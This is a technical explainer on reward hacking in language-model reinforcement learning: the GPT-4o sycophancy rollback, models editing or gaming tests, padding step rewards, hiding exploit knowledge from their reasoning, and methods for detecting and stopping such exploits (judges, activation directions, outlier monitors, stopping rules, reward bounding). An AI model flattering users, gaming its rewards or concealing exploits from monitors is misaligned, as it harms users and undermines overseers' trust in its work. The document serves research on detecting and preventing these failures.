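In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, and withdrew it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later.

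The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, and ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the effect worse. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. These are early conclusions, and the company has not published experiments that remove one change at a time.

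OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good. A small group of users who tried the update liked it, but none of the tests that guided the release decision measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users who tried it had liked it.

The trial with users was a poor check on this exploit because it measured, among other things, the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that training had just optimised. If a model learns to get better ratings through flattery, the flattery will look like an improvement in a trial based on ratings.

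### When retraining the reward model helps

Developers can collect new comparisons of the language model's latest answers and train a new reward model on them. If annotators see that the answers have become too long, the new reward model can stop rewarding length.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate that splitting training over a total distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, raises the final true reward by $\beta d \log k$. In the earlier example, four stages covering the same total distance of 7.4 would give a true reward of 1.76 instead of 0.74. The estimate assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every stage and that the stages' distances add up to the total.

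In the four-round experiment by Wolf and colleagues, the gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed from round to round, but the gains shrank after three rounds and some over-optimisation remained after four. Training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far worked better than using only the latest ones or a sample of fixed size. Averaging the scores of successive reward models was less effective than training on all the comparisons when the reward models were smallest, but nearly as effective when they were about twice as large.

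These results depend on accurate labels. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the labels came from the gold reward model, which no exploit could fool because the experiment defined success by that model's score. Williams and colleagues also collected new feedback on the latest outputs in every round, but the manipulation got worse because the users giving the feedback rewarded it. New data stops an exploit from amplifying itself if the people who supply the data recognise the exploit, but makes the amplification worse if the exploit works on them.

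If people prefer one answer to another with probability $f$, a reward model usually learns to score the first answer $\log\frac{f}{1-f}$ higher than the second. Suppose two answers differ only in flattery. A well-fitted reward model then favors the flattering one if annotators choose it more than half the time. It deducts 0.41 points for flattery if they choose that answer 40% of the time, and adds 0.41 if they choose it 60% of the time. More data of the same kind only makes this estimate more precise.

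Suppose that 2% of users prefer the flattering answer 90% of the time and the rest prefer it 20% of the time. A reward model without information about the user fits the average preference of 21% and deducts 1.3 points for flattery. One that can identify the vulnerable 2% adds 2.2 points for flattering them. So although personalised reward models predict preferences better, they could increase the likelihood of the targeting that Williams and colleagues found.

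Retraining can fail even with good labels if the language model's outputs have lost their variety, as in Wolf and colleagues' experiment, or if old outputs return through the fine-tuning data, as happened with OpenAI's goblins.

### Sudden takeover or slow drift?

RLHF shows both patterns, but slow drift is more common in the published measurements. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained models on legal and financial questions with language models as graders. Average answer length grew from about 1,900 tokens on legal questions and 2,400 on financial ones to about 4,900, just below the limit of 5,000. This happened with every grader in that part of the study, and by the end the limit cut off between 35% and 96% of answers. These runs had no effective KL penalty. The paper could not determine how much of the extra length was useful.

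Drift can also continue from one model to the next. OpenAI found that the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers after the launch of GPT-5.1, with a larger increase after GPT-5.4. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions, making the word roughly 80 times as frequent there as elsewhere. During training, mentions grew by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. Each mention was harmless, so no single evaluation result or training measurement drew attention to the trend.

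Sudden changes also occur. In one run in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, the average answer shrank from 808 tokens at step 9 to about one token by step 49, and the model ended up worse than before training. The paper did not test for reward hacking, so the cause could be a grader that accepted nearly empty answers or a more general breakdown of training. A rare phrase or format that a reward model scores far too highly should also suddenly become common, because it would spread in the same way as a coding exploit.

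The sycophancy in the GPT-4o update looked sudden to users because they received the whole change at once. OpenAI has not published how it developed during training, so it could have grown gradually over many steps before release.

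## Detecting a takeover in time to stop

To stop a run before exploits take over, a developer needs a test that the exploits do not already pass. The run's own logs are the easiest data to check and include every prompt, output, reward, probability and gradient, but *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that a developer cannot tell from these logs alone whether the accepted outputs are exploits.

### Why the training record is not enough

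The proof compares two runs with the same starting model, prompts, verifier and random choices. They differ only in which answers count as correct. In the honest run, every output that the verifier accepts is correct, while in the hacked run some accepted outputs are wrong. The training algorithm uses only the verifier's reward, so both runs sample the same first output, give it the same reward and make the same update. The two models are still identical after that update, so the same reasoning applies to every later step, and the runs end with identical logs.

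Because the two runs produce identical logs, a monitor that reads only the logs must give the same result for both. It either raises a false alarm in the honest run or misses the exploits in the hacked one. Randomizing the monitor does not help, because an alarm that goes off in 90% of hacked runs will also go off in 90% of honest ones. Longer logs do not help either, because the extra entries are also identical.

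Even when exploits are known to exist, a monitor that uses only the logs cannot reliably identify them. Suppose the correct answers and exploits among the accepted outputs traded labels. The logs would stay the same, so the monitor would judge each output the same way. Each judgment would be right in one case and wrong in the other, so the monitor's error rate must be at least 50% in one of them. Automatic corrections that use only the logs fail for the same reason, because an update that makes exploits rarer in one case makes correct answers rarer in the other.

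These results rule out a guarantee, but a monitor can still work well in a particular environment if it has knowledge that excludes one of the two cases. For example, someone who reads an empty `run_tests()` in the logs needs outside knowledge of Python to see that it checks nothing. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* compares this to power grid security, where defenders use a model of how the grid operates to identify which attacks would cause physical harm.

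The most direct source of extra information is an audit, a trustworthy check of whether one accepted output is correct. If 5% of accepted outputs are exploits, 59 random audits have a 95% chance of including at least one. Reaching the same chance takes 299 audits if 1% are exploits, and almost 3,000 if 0.1% are. Auditing can therefore find an exploit well before it dominates, though probably not when it first appears. Once a developer has seen an example, searching for others like it takes much less work.

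### What each signal needs and how it fails

Other signals bring in outside knowledge less directly.

| Signal | What it needs beyond the logs | When it reacts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump in reward | An estimate of the model's honest ability | After exploits become common | Real learning also raises reward |
| Held-out test | A better check than the training reward | When true performance stalls or falls | The exploit may fool this test too |
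| Language-model judge | A judge that understands the task | When exploits reach a few per cent | False alarms outnumber rare exploits |
| Concept direction in activations | Example sentences and access to the model's activations | When exploits reach a few per cent | The model may not represent the exploit as a shortcut |
| Direct questions | A set of known exploits | Before exploits become common | It measures ability, not use |
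| Outliers in a reward model | A specially trained reward model | When outputs move away from the starting model's | Good new answers can also be outliers |

A jump in reward helps reveal a takeover only if the developer knows roughly how much the model could earn without exploits. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Phi-4-mini-instruct solved 15.2% of LeetCode test problems after training without the loophole. At that solve rate, it would average about 0.95 points per answer if all its programs compiled. An average of 2 points would be very suspicious, but the model would reach it only once exploits made up about 41% of its answers. An average of 1.2 could come from exploits in 10% of answers or from an honest solve rate of 23%. Reward also stays flat when exploits replace honest solutions that earn the same amount.

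A held-out test avoids this ambiguity if it is stricter than the training reward, but it fails if it shares the reward's flaw, as OpenAI's user trial did before the GPT-4o release. A developer could also train directly on a stricter test, but the test may need expert labour for every answer, and it would become another proxy for the model to exploit. Using it only to choose among 20 checkpoints applies far less optimisation pressure than using it for thousands of training rewards.

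### How early a judge can raise the alarm

A language-model judge can recognise an exploit that nobody has described to it. *From Rebound to Remedy* asked Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku only whether an output appeared to exploit the evaluator, without mentioning rewritten tests.

Exploits are hard to detect early in training because they are rare. Suppose a judge flags 95% of exploits and 1% of other outputs. When exploits make up 0.1% of outputs, only 9% of the flagged outputs are real exploits. But to stop a run, the developer only needs to know that the number of flags has risen. In a batch of 256 outputs, this judge would flag 2.6 by mistake on average. An alarm set at eight flags per batch would go off by chance about once in 200 steps, and would probably go off in any given step once exploits reached 2.3% of outputs. In practice, false flags might cluster on certain prompts, which would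 call for a higher threshold.

Even an alarm at 3% leaves little time. Under the growth equation for standardised advantages and groups of 16, an exploit that grows from 0.09% to 25% spends 96% of that time below 3%. When Beigi and colleagues returned a repaired model to its flawed tests, the exploit took 22 steps to go from 3% to 25%. An automatic stop can act within 22 steps, but a weekly review of the logs might come too late.

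The judge should read the program as well as the model's reasoning, because the model in that study sometimes left its knowledge of an exploit out of its reasoning.

### Directions for shortcuts

*From Rebound to Remedy* also tests a signal inside the model. The test uses 80 pairs of sentences written for the paper about taking shortcuts, none of them about programming. In one pair, someone judged by how many support tickets they close either closes them without fixing anything or fixes the underlying problem. The "shortcut" direction is the average difference, over 60 pairs, between the model's activations for the two kinds of sentence, taken at the last token in layers 60% to 75% of the way through the network. It ranked the two sentences correctly in all 20 remaining pairs.

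Each coding answer was then scored by how far its activations pointed along this direction. A randomly chosen exploit scored higher than a randomly chosen non-exploit 97% of the time, where chance is 50%. For directions representing verbosity, formality and code style, the figure was only 51% to 57%, so differences in length or formatting alone don't explain the result.

Detecting rare exploits requires a low false-alarm rate, and at such a rate a direction with a score of 97 could still miss many of them. If the scores of exploits and other answers followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold with 1% false alarms would catch about 63% of the exploits. A batch alarm set at eight flags would then need an exploit rate of about 3.4% to go off, which is not much higher than the rate needed with the imaginary judge above. The direction also takes less compute, because it needs no second model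 to read every answer.

The direction is available from the first training step because it is computed from the model before reinforcement learning. Directions recomputed after training were almost the same, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. Beigi and colleagues, by contrast, computed their directions at step 200 of the run they were studying, so those directions could not have been used for a warning during that run, though they might help in a later one. They separated high-scoring from low-scoring examples with scores of 81 to 86, even on held-out kinds of exploit.

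Researchers have tested the shortcut direction on only one kind of exploit. Most of the exploits also came late in training, so general drift in the activations could explain some of the separation, although scores stayed flat in runs without the loophole. Several of the example sentences describe gaming a metric or an evaluator, so the direction may combine a preference for easy options with information about how the scoring works. It might also miss an exploit that the model treats as a correct solution, as the model trained by Beigi and colleagues did early in its run.

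### Asking the model

In the run by Beigi and colleagues, questioning the model directly gave early warning of sustained hacking. The PRIME score measured the share of known exploits that the model could fully explain. When the score was about 0.15, sustained hacking was more than 60 steps away. At 0.35 it was about 40 steps away, and at 0.55 about 20.

The 0.35 threshold comes from this run and was not fixed in advance, so another model might need a different one. Asking the questions also requires a set of programs that exploit the evaluator, and a developer who already has such a set can usually close the loopholes they use. Direct questions are therefore most useful when the known loopholes are hard to close, or as a sign that the model might find others.

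### Outliers in a reward model

For learned reward models, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) look for answers unlike those the language model gave before reinforcement learning. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, they train a reward model that compresses each answer into a short vector $s$. The training objective favours vectors that predict which answer people preferred and penalises any other information about the answer, to discard features that do not matter to people.

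They then collect the vectors for answers from the starting model and calculate their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, which describes how widely they spread in each direction. The distance of a new answer is

$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu)}.$$

This Mahalanobis distance measures a shift relative to how much ordinary answers vary in that direction. Suppose the vectors have two dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in one and 0.1 in the other. A shift of 0.5 in the wide direction gives a distance of 0.5, and 88% of ordinary answers are at least that far from the mean. The same shift in the narrow direction gives a distance of 5, and about four in a million ordinary answers are that far away. The straight-line distance is 0.5 for both shifts, and in the experiments it did not clearly separate hacked answers from ordinary ones.

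Miao and colleagues track the share of a model's answers that are outliers during training. They count an answer as an outlier if fewer than 1% of the starting model's answers would lie so far from the center, assuming that those answers follow a bell curve in every direction. When they trained four language models of seven or eight billion parameters with an ordinary reward model, the share stayed low at first and then rose sharply.

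A steady drift in length or tone could cause a sharp rise in outliers and look like a sudden takeover on this chart. In one dimension, a shift of one standard deviation would make 6% of answers outliers, a shift of two would make 28%, and a shift of three would make 66%. This steep rise is useful for deciding when to stop, because it turns slow drift into a visible alarm.

The evidence that outliers are exploits comes from GPT-4, which labelled answers as hacked if they were too cautious, off-topic, long-winded or repetitive. The result therefore covers familiar kinds of bad answer. An answer can also differ from the starting model's because it is better, and an exploit that resembles ordinary answers will not be an outlier.

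The method works only with the compressed representation. In an ordinary reward model, outliers were more scattered and did not reliably correspond to hacked answers. *InfoRM* (2024), an earlier version, used a different measure based on clusters of answers and had the same restriction. Developers can still train against an ordinary reward model and use the compressed one only as a monitor.

### A rule for stopping in time

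Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a stopping rule that requires a limit on how much the proxy and the true reward can disagree, but no direct measurement of the true reward.

They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions discounted. Expected reward is a linear function of these frequencies, so each reward function has one direction of steepest improvement. The disagreement between the proxy and the true reward is the angle between their directions. Suppose the developer knows that this angle is at most $\theta$, and training is moving at an angle $\varphi$ to the proxy's direction. The proxy reward then rises in proportion to $\cos\varphi$. In the worst case, the true reward's direction is at an angle of $\varphi + \theta$ to the movement, and true reward starts to fall once this exceeds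 90°. That happens when $\cos\varphi < \sin\theta$, which gives the rule: stop when

$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy reward}}{\text{distance moved}} < \sin\theta \times (\text{largest possible gain per unit of distance}).$$

If $\theta$ is 10°, training can continue until the gain falls to 17% of its maximum rate. Training must stop at 50% if $\theta$ is 30°, and at 87% if $\theta$ is 60°.

The rule prevents any loss of true reward as long as $\theta$ is not too small. If the gain per unit of distance also falls steadily during training, the rule stops at the point with the best worst-case result. If the gain doesn't fall steadily, the rule may stop training too soon, but it still prevents any loss of true reward. If $\theta$ is too small, the result can be as bad as never stopping.

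Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small simulated worlds, such as grids with a goal and a cliff, where they could calculate the true reward. Without the rule, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. With it, true reward never fell, but stopping lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss is large because the rule stops training when any possible true reward would start to fall, even if most would keep rising.

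A small example shows why the rule would work poorly with verifiers. Suppose a prompt has three possible outputs: a correct answer, an exploit and a failed answer. The proxy rewards are 1, 1 and 0, and the true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Because the probabilities must sum to one, only differences between rewards matter, and the angle between the two reward functions is 60°. The rule therefore requires the proxy to increase at 87% or more of its maximum rate. Replacing failed answers with either exploits or correct answers gives exactly 87%. If exploits also start to replace correct answers, the rate drops and the rule stops training, but the same happens if correct answers start to replace exploits. Like the monitors in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, the rule can't distinguish exploits from correct answers, so it pessimistically stops training in both cases.

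For a language model, the frequencies cover every possible text, so a developer can only estimate them from samples. The estimate may be noisy and take a lot of compute.

### KL budgets

A simpler rule is to stop once the KL divergence from the starting model reaches a fixed budget. This suits learned reward models because the true reward changes slowly near its peak. In the earlier example based on Gao and colleagues' formula, stopping at less than a third of the KL divergence at the peak would still give almost 90% of the maximum true reward.

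No limit on KL divergence would reliably block a rare coding exploit while still allowing useful learning. Raising the honest solve rate on one problem from 5% to 100% takes at least 3 nats of KL divergence. On a problem the model cannot solve, the same 3 nats could raise the probability of an exploit from 0.09% to about 53%. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* gives a general bound of $\sqrt{K/2}$ on how much a KL divergence of $K$ can change the probability of an exploit. To guarantee a change of no more than 10 percentage points, $K$ would have to stay below 0.02, which would also prevent most useful learning.

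### A stopping example

A reasonable alarm can come late, as the main training run by Beigi and colleagues shows. The pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100. Exploits did not reach 25% of rollouts until step 164, so an alarm at that level would have come about 64 steps after the best model. Those steps were about 39% of the run so far. A live alarm would have come slightly later, because the study's definition requires a second evaluation above 25%.

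A lower threshold would have helped, but a count of exploits can miss the start of the decline. In the study, a program counts as an exploit only if it scores below 0.1 on the complete tests. Before exploits took over, the model increasingly wrote programs that passed the incomplete tests but only partly solved the problem. These programs lowered the true pass rate without adding to the count.

The table compares three rules. The held-out rule stops training after three evaluations in a row without a new best score, with evaluations assumed to run every ten steps.

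| Stopping rule | Stops at step | Steps after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| PRIME score reaches 0.35 | 124 | 24 |
| No new best held-out score in three evaluations | 130 | 30 |
| Exploits reach 25% of rollouts | 164 | 64 |

The held-out rule needs no examples of exploits and stops training almost as early as direct questioning does, but its timing depends on noise in the test scores. The study's final test set has 449 problems. With one answer to each, a score of 49% has a standard error of 2.4 percentage points. The evaluation at step 120 could set a new best score by chance and postpone the stop by 20 steps.

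All three rules lead to the same model if the developer has saved a checkpoint near step 100, so regular saving matters more than a perfect alarm. With such a checkpoint, an early alarm only saves computation. The chosen checkpoint's score will be somewhat too high, because picking the highest of several noisy scores favours lucky ones. Among 20 equally good checkpoints with independent errors of 2.4 points, the highest-scoring one would appear about 4 points better than it was. Scoring the chosen checkpoint again on new problems corrects for this.

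Without a saved checkpoint to return to, stopping late can leave a model that is worse at solving problems. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Phi-4-mini-instruct was trained with a loophole that let it edit the tests. When it could no longer edit them, it solved only 1.2% of LeetCode test problems, compared with 15.2% after training without the loophole. On HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems, it scored 57.3% after training with the loophole and 68.2% after training without it.

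### Why one earlier run is a poor guide

A developer might train once, note the step at which exploits took over, and stop the next run just before that step. If the two runs use the same set-up, exploits are equally likely to take over first in either, so this plan fails about half the time. With five earlier runs, stopping just before the earliest takeover still fails one time in six. Reducing the risk to one in 20 takes 19 earlier runs. Deng and colleagues report an average of 49 GPU-hours per run for their larger model, so 19 runs would take about 930 GPU-hours.

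Under their definition, half of all rollouts are already exploits at onset, so a safe stopping point has to be well before it. Earlier runs can help decide how often to evaluate, but they cannot replace evaluation during the run itself.

### Roll back, or repair and continue?

After an alarm, the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint or repair the reward and continue from the current one. Going back without repairing the reward would lead to another takeover, possibly sooner, because the earlier checkpoint may already produce more exploits than the original model.

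Repairing the reward and continuing the run can work. When Beigi and colleagues switched to the complete tests at step 180, fully correct programs recovered to about 49% of rollouts, but this only matched the pass rate's earlier peak at step 100. Restarting from a step-100 checkpoint with the complete tests would probably have been better, since the model would have begun at that level with fewer exploits to remove, but the study did not test this.

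Going back to an earlier checkpoint makes more sense if the repair might be incomplete. Under the growth equation with groups of 16, an exploit at 0.3% of outputs takes about eight times as long to reach 25% as one at 3%. A checkpoint with a slightly lower score but far fewer exploits could therefore be the safer choice. Going back also makes sense when the model has picked up habits that nobody fully understands. Anthropic, for example, discarded three days of training because of the model's notes to "the reviewer".

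Continuing is more attractive when the run is long and expensive and the flaw affects only a few environments. Most of the training since the last clean checkpoint is then still useful, as long as the model writes enough honest answers for the repaired reward to reinforce.

### Task orders that delay the takeover

Deng and colleagues used SimHack, their simulator of exploit growth, to look for ways to train longer before having to stop. They kept the same problems and changed only their order. For comparison, they used four ordinary orders: random, most hack-prone first, most hack-prone last, and easiest first. They then designed other orders by hand, simulated them, and chose the four most promising for real training.

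In real runs, takeover came 96.6% later on average with the chosen orders than with the ordinary ones. Across all eight orders, the simulated and real onsets had a rank correlation of 0.79, so the simulator was a good but imperfect guide to which order was safer. The researchers did not train with the orders the simulator rejected, so the result does not show how much of the delay came from the simulator rather than from sensible design.

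The extra training time improved honest performance only slightly. Before onset, the share of correct answers without hacking was 4.7% higher in relative terms, equivalent to an increase from 20% to 20.9%. If exploits took over at step 100 with an ordinary order, the chosen orders would delay the takeover by about 97 steps. That delay is probably more useful for noticing the exploit than for improving honest performance.

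SimHack also estimates how much rewarding an exploit on one problem encourages exploits on the others. In the environment that displays its example tests, the problem with the strongest effect is to count the ways to colour a grid. The model's program returned the expected numbers for the three displayed examples and zero for every other grid. Developers could rank problems by this estimated effect to decide which to inspect before an expensive run.

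## Clipping, bounding and gating the reward

Stopping a run early leaves the incentive to exploit the reward in place for the next run. A developer can try to weaken that incentive by limiting the reward any answer can receive.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) notes that early reinforcement learning agents learning Atari games received the change in the game's score as their reward, clipped to between −1 and 1. Clipping allowed the same training settings to work for games that score in single points and games that score in thousands, but agents could no longer distinguish large score gains from small ones.

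### When a ceiling changes nothing

In the LeetCode example, a correct program and an exploit both earn 3.5 points, and a failed program earns 0.5. With a ceiling of 1, the correct program and the exploit both earn 1. With a ceiling of 0.5, all three earn 0.5 and the model learns nothing. No ceiling can separate the correct program from the exploit, because clipping depends only on the score and their scores are equal. Wang and colleagues observe that a flawed evaluator can give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score, and any function of that score will then have the same value for both.

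The ceiling of 1 shrinks the gap between success and failure from 3 points to 0.5. Under plain policy gradient, each update would reinforce both exploits and honest solutions one-sixth as strongly. Under GRPO, the smaller gap makes no difference, because standardising the advantages removes the reward's scale.

### Clipping the update

PPO's clipping restrains the update and leaves the reward alone. If $\rho$ is the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, and $\epsilon$ is the limit, typically 0.2, PPO maximises

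$$\min\big(\rho \hat A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\big).$$

*ODIN* (2024), which proposes a method for removing length bias from reward models, presents clipping the policy update as a defence against over-optimisation, because training stops raising the probability of a high-scoring answer once it has risen by 20%.

These increases compound from batch to batch. If an exploit depends on one unlikely token, and every batch raises that token's probability by the full 20%, the exploit grows from 0.09% to half of all answers in 35 batches. With two such tokens, this takes 18 batches.

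Recent methods often set the upper limit higher than the lower one, which *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes as a way to balance exploration and exploitation. An upper limit of 28% cuts the 35 batches to 26. The higher limit lets the probabilities of both rare correct answers and rare exploits grow faster.

### Bounding extreme scores

Limits on reward are more useful when a learned reward model gives very high scores to bad answers. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, pass the score through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. If $r$ is the score of the model's answer, and $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of an answer to the same prompt from the model before reinforcement learning, the training reward is

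$$r_{\text{RL}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r-r_{\text{ref}})}}.$$

The reward is the reward model's estimate of the probability that people would prefer the new answer to the reference answer. An answer with the same raw score as the reference gets 0.5. Scoring one point above the reference adds 0.23, whereas going from five points above to ten adds less than 0.01.

Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for one pass over about 33,000 preference examples and compared the sigmoid with seven other methods. The table shows how often another language model, DeepSeek-V3, chose each trained model's answers over those of the model before reinforcement learning, after a correction for length.

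| Reward used in training | Upper limit | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | None | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around its running mean | Moves with the scores | 0% |
| Score rescaled between the lowest and highest so far | Moves with the scores | 67.0% |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid | Fixed | 47.6% |
| Sigmoid | Fixed | 70.8% |

The hard clip probably failed because its ceiling follows the running mean, which rises as the model learns to get higher scores. In a separate test, a fixed ceiling reduced reward hacking. The rescaled score also has a moving limit, and its win rate fell during a second pass over the data, while the sigmoid's held up. But the logarithm's result shows that a fixed limit is not enough by itself.

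In one severe failure, a user asked for presentation slides on chip design in aerospace, and a model trained on raw scores produced a meaningless string of technical and aerospace words.

The sigmoid delays this kind of failure but does not prevent it. The reward model's preferences matched DeepSeek-V3's reasonably well up to a sigmoid reward of about 0.8, or 1.4 points above the reference. The sigmoid still has 64% of its initial slope at that point, and 18% at three points above the reference. Training therefore continues to favour higher scores, though less strongly, after they stop tracking quality. Fu and colleagues report that the sigmoid did little to improve the best checkpoint of a run. Its main benefit was that a developer had longer to stop training safely.

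Further tests compared raw scores with the sigmoid on four base models. Under PPO, Gemma2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with raw scores but remained stable with the sigmoid. The benefit was smaller under GRPO. Llama-3.1-8B's win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with raw scores and ended near 62% with the sigmoid. Qwen3-4B-Base's final win rate was slightly higher with raw scores (84%) than with the sigmoid (81%).

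Standardisation probably explains part of the difference. If seven answers score five points above the reference and one scores six, the sigmoid shrinks the best answer's lead from 1 to 0.004, but GRPO gives that answer an advantage of 2.65 with or without it. The sigmoid can still help when one extreme score dominates a group. Suppose five answers score 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 10 points above the reference. With raw scores, the extreme answer gets an advantage of 1.98 and the other four get negative advantages. With the sigmoid, the extreme answer gets 1.56, and the advantage of the answer at 1.5 points rises from −0.29 to +0.49.

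Fu and colleagues attribute much of the benefit under PPO to its effect on the value model, which they think learns poorly from very large rewards and then causes overly aggressive updates. They prove that the variance of the total discounted reward is at most $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is one million at their setting of $\gamma = 0.999$. The variance is in fact at most 0.25, because the sigmoid reward lies between 0 and 1 and arrives only once, at the end of the answer.

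An unstable value model is the closest thing in this evidence to the lasting error in the addiction explanation. But Llama-3.1-8B hacked its reward under GRPO, which has no value model, so value-model errors can make over-optimisation worse but are not its basic cause.

Bounding also strengthens the KL penalty relative to the reward. A sigmoid reward that starts at 0.5 can rise by at most 0.5. With the study's penalty coefficient of 0.005, that rise can offset the penalty on a KL divergence of at most 100, whereas a ten-point gain in raw score would offset the penalty on a divergence of 2,000.

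### Rare answers with enormous scores

If the reward is unbounded, the KL penalty can fail completely. Kwa and colleagues prove that if a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence and no improvement in true quality. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential.

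The policy achieves this by very rarely giving answers that score far higher than they should. In each row of the table, such answers add at least about 10 points to the average score. The original model scores above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$ in the heavy-tailed case and $e^{-t}$ in the light-tailed case.

| Score of the extreme answers | Share of answers | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
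|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 10.0 |

If each answer can earn at most one point, an answer the model gives 0.01% of the time adds at most 0.0001 to the average reward, so the model can no longer raise its average much through rare answers. The bound has to apply to each answer. Kwa and colleagues point out that putting only the average through a sigmoid would not help, because rare answers with extreme rewards could still push the result close to its maximum with almost no increase in KL divergence.

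They found no sign of heavy tails in practice. When Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, the scores roughly followed a bell curve. A direct search for token sequences with high scores also found little to exploit. Using the best one in 1% of answers would add 13.35 units of KL divergence and raise the average score by about 0.02. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, and future reward models could behave differently.

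The collapses in Fu and colleagues' experiments do not fit this mechanism either, since a win rate near zero means almost every answer had become worse. Kwa and colleagues suggest that over-optimisation happens with light tails because the reward model's errors depend on answer quality, so the answers it overrates most also tend to be bad. A bound limits the reward for these answers but does not correct their ranking.

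Bounding the reward can also create a new flaw when large values reflect real outcomes. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent with clipped profits, which would get the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

### Rewards that add up over steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, so a model can earn more reward by writing more steps. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO on mathematics problems with these scores as rewards. The model learned to add trivial steps, some just a single word or an emoji, and one solution collected 146 points. A correct answer was worth 5 points in the main set-up, so six trivial steps with scores near 0.95 would outweigh it.

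They tested two ways to bound the total. Their "Clip" subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each step's score and caps the result at zero:

$$\min(r_k - \eta,\; 0).$$

Good steps then get zero reward and bad steps get a negative reward. The same paper's "Delta" method rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's, except that the second-to-last step gets its full score and the final step gets nothing extra. If the first three steps of a four-step solution score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, their rewards are 0.1, −0.15 and 0.95. These add up to 0.9, the first step's score, and adding more steps later doesn't change that total.

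| Reward | Accuracy on the MATH test |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% |
| Correct answers only | 30.6% |
| Correct answers and raw step scores | 11.2% |
| Correct answers and Clip | 30.3% |
| Correct answers and Delta | 30.7% |
| Correct answers, Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

The figure for raw step scores comes from the first of five passes over the data, because accuracy fell further in later passes. Standardising the step scores only postponed the problem, with accuracy at 29.7% after the second pass and 12.4% after the fifth. Clip and Delta clearly removed the damage, but together they beat training on correct answers alone by less than one percentage point, which could be chance.

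This fits the rising-score explanation better than the addiction explanation. Each additional step earned more reward, and the exploit disappeared when additional steps no longer did.

Later methods also try to keep step scores from competing with correctness. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes PURE, which bases a solution's credit on its lowest step score instead of the sum of its step scores. *Cliff* (2026) can give partial credit for the part of a wrong solution before its first mistake. It shows that a correct solution always earns more in total if the partial credit per token is less than the length of a typical correct solution divided by the maximum length, a ratio of about 0.3. Preventing wrong solutions from gaining credit by padding the part before the mistake would require a much stricter condition, so the main experiments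 give no partial credit.

*ReCode* (2025) gives a reward for good reasoning only when the program passes its tests. When every program in a group passes, GRPO would otherwise give them all an advantage of zero, but the reasoning score can still separate better solutions from worse ones. If the tests have a loophole, the passing programs can include both exploits and honest solutions, and training then favors whichever kind gets the higher reasoning score.

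### An easy side reward and a hard main one

Developers often add a side reward, for example for brevity, to the main reward for correctness. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) show in *Multi-Reward Hacking* that adding the two can destroy the main skill even when each reward measures its target accurately.

Their theoretical model has three behaviours: an easy one, a hard one and one that earns nothing. The easy behaviour always earns the side reward, and earns the main reward as well with probability $\eta$. The hard behaviour earns both with probability $\eta$. Otherwise, it earns the main reward alone with probability $\rho$ and nothing with probability $1-\rho$. If each reward is worth one point, the easy behaviour's average lead is

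$$(1+\eta) - [\,2\eta + (1-\eta)\rho\,] = (1-\eta)(1-\rho).$$

With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the averages are 1.10 and 1.01. Li and colleagues prove that GRPO then converges to the easy behaviour from any starting mixture if $\eta$ and $\rho$ are both below 1. The theorem describes the average update, without sampling noise, and applies to any rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives credit for earning only one of them.

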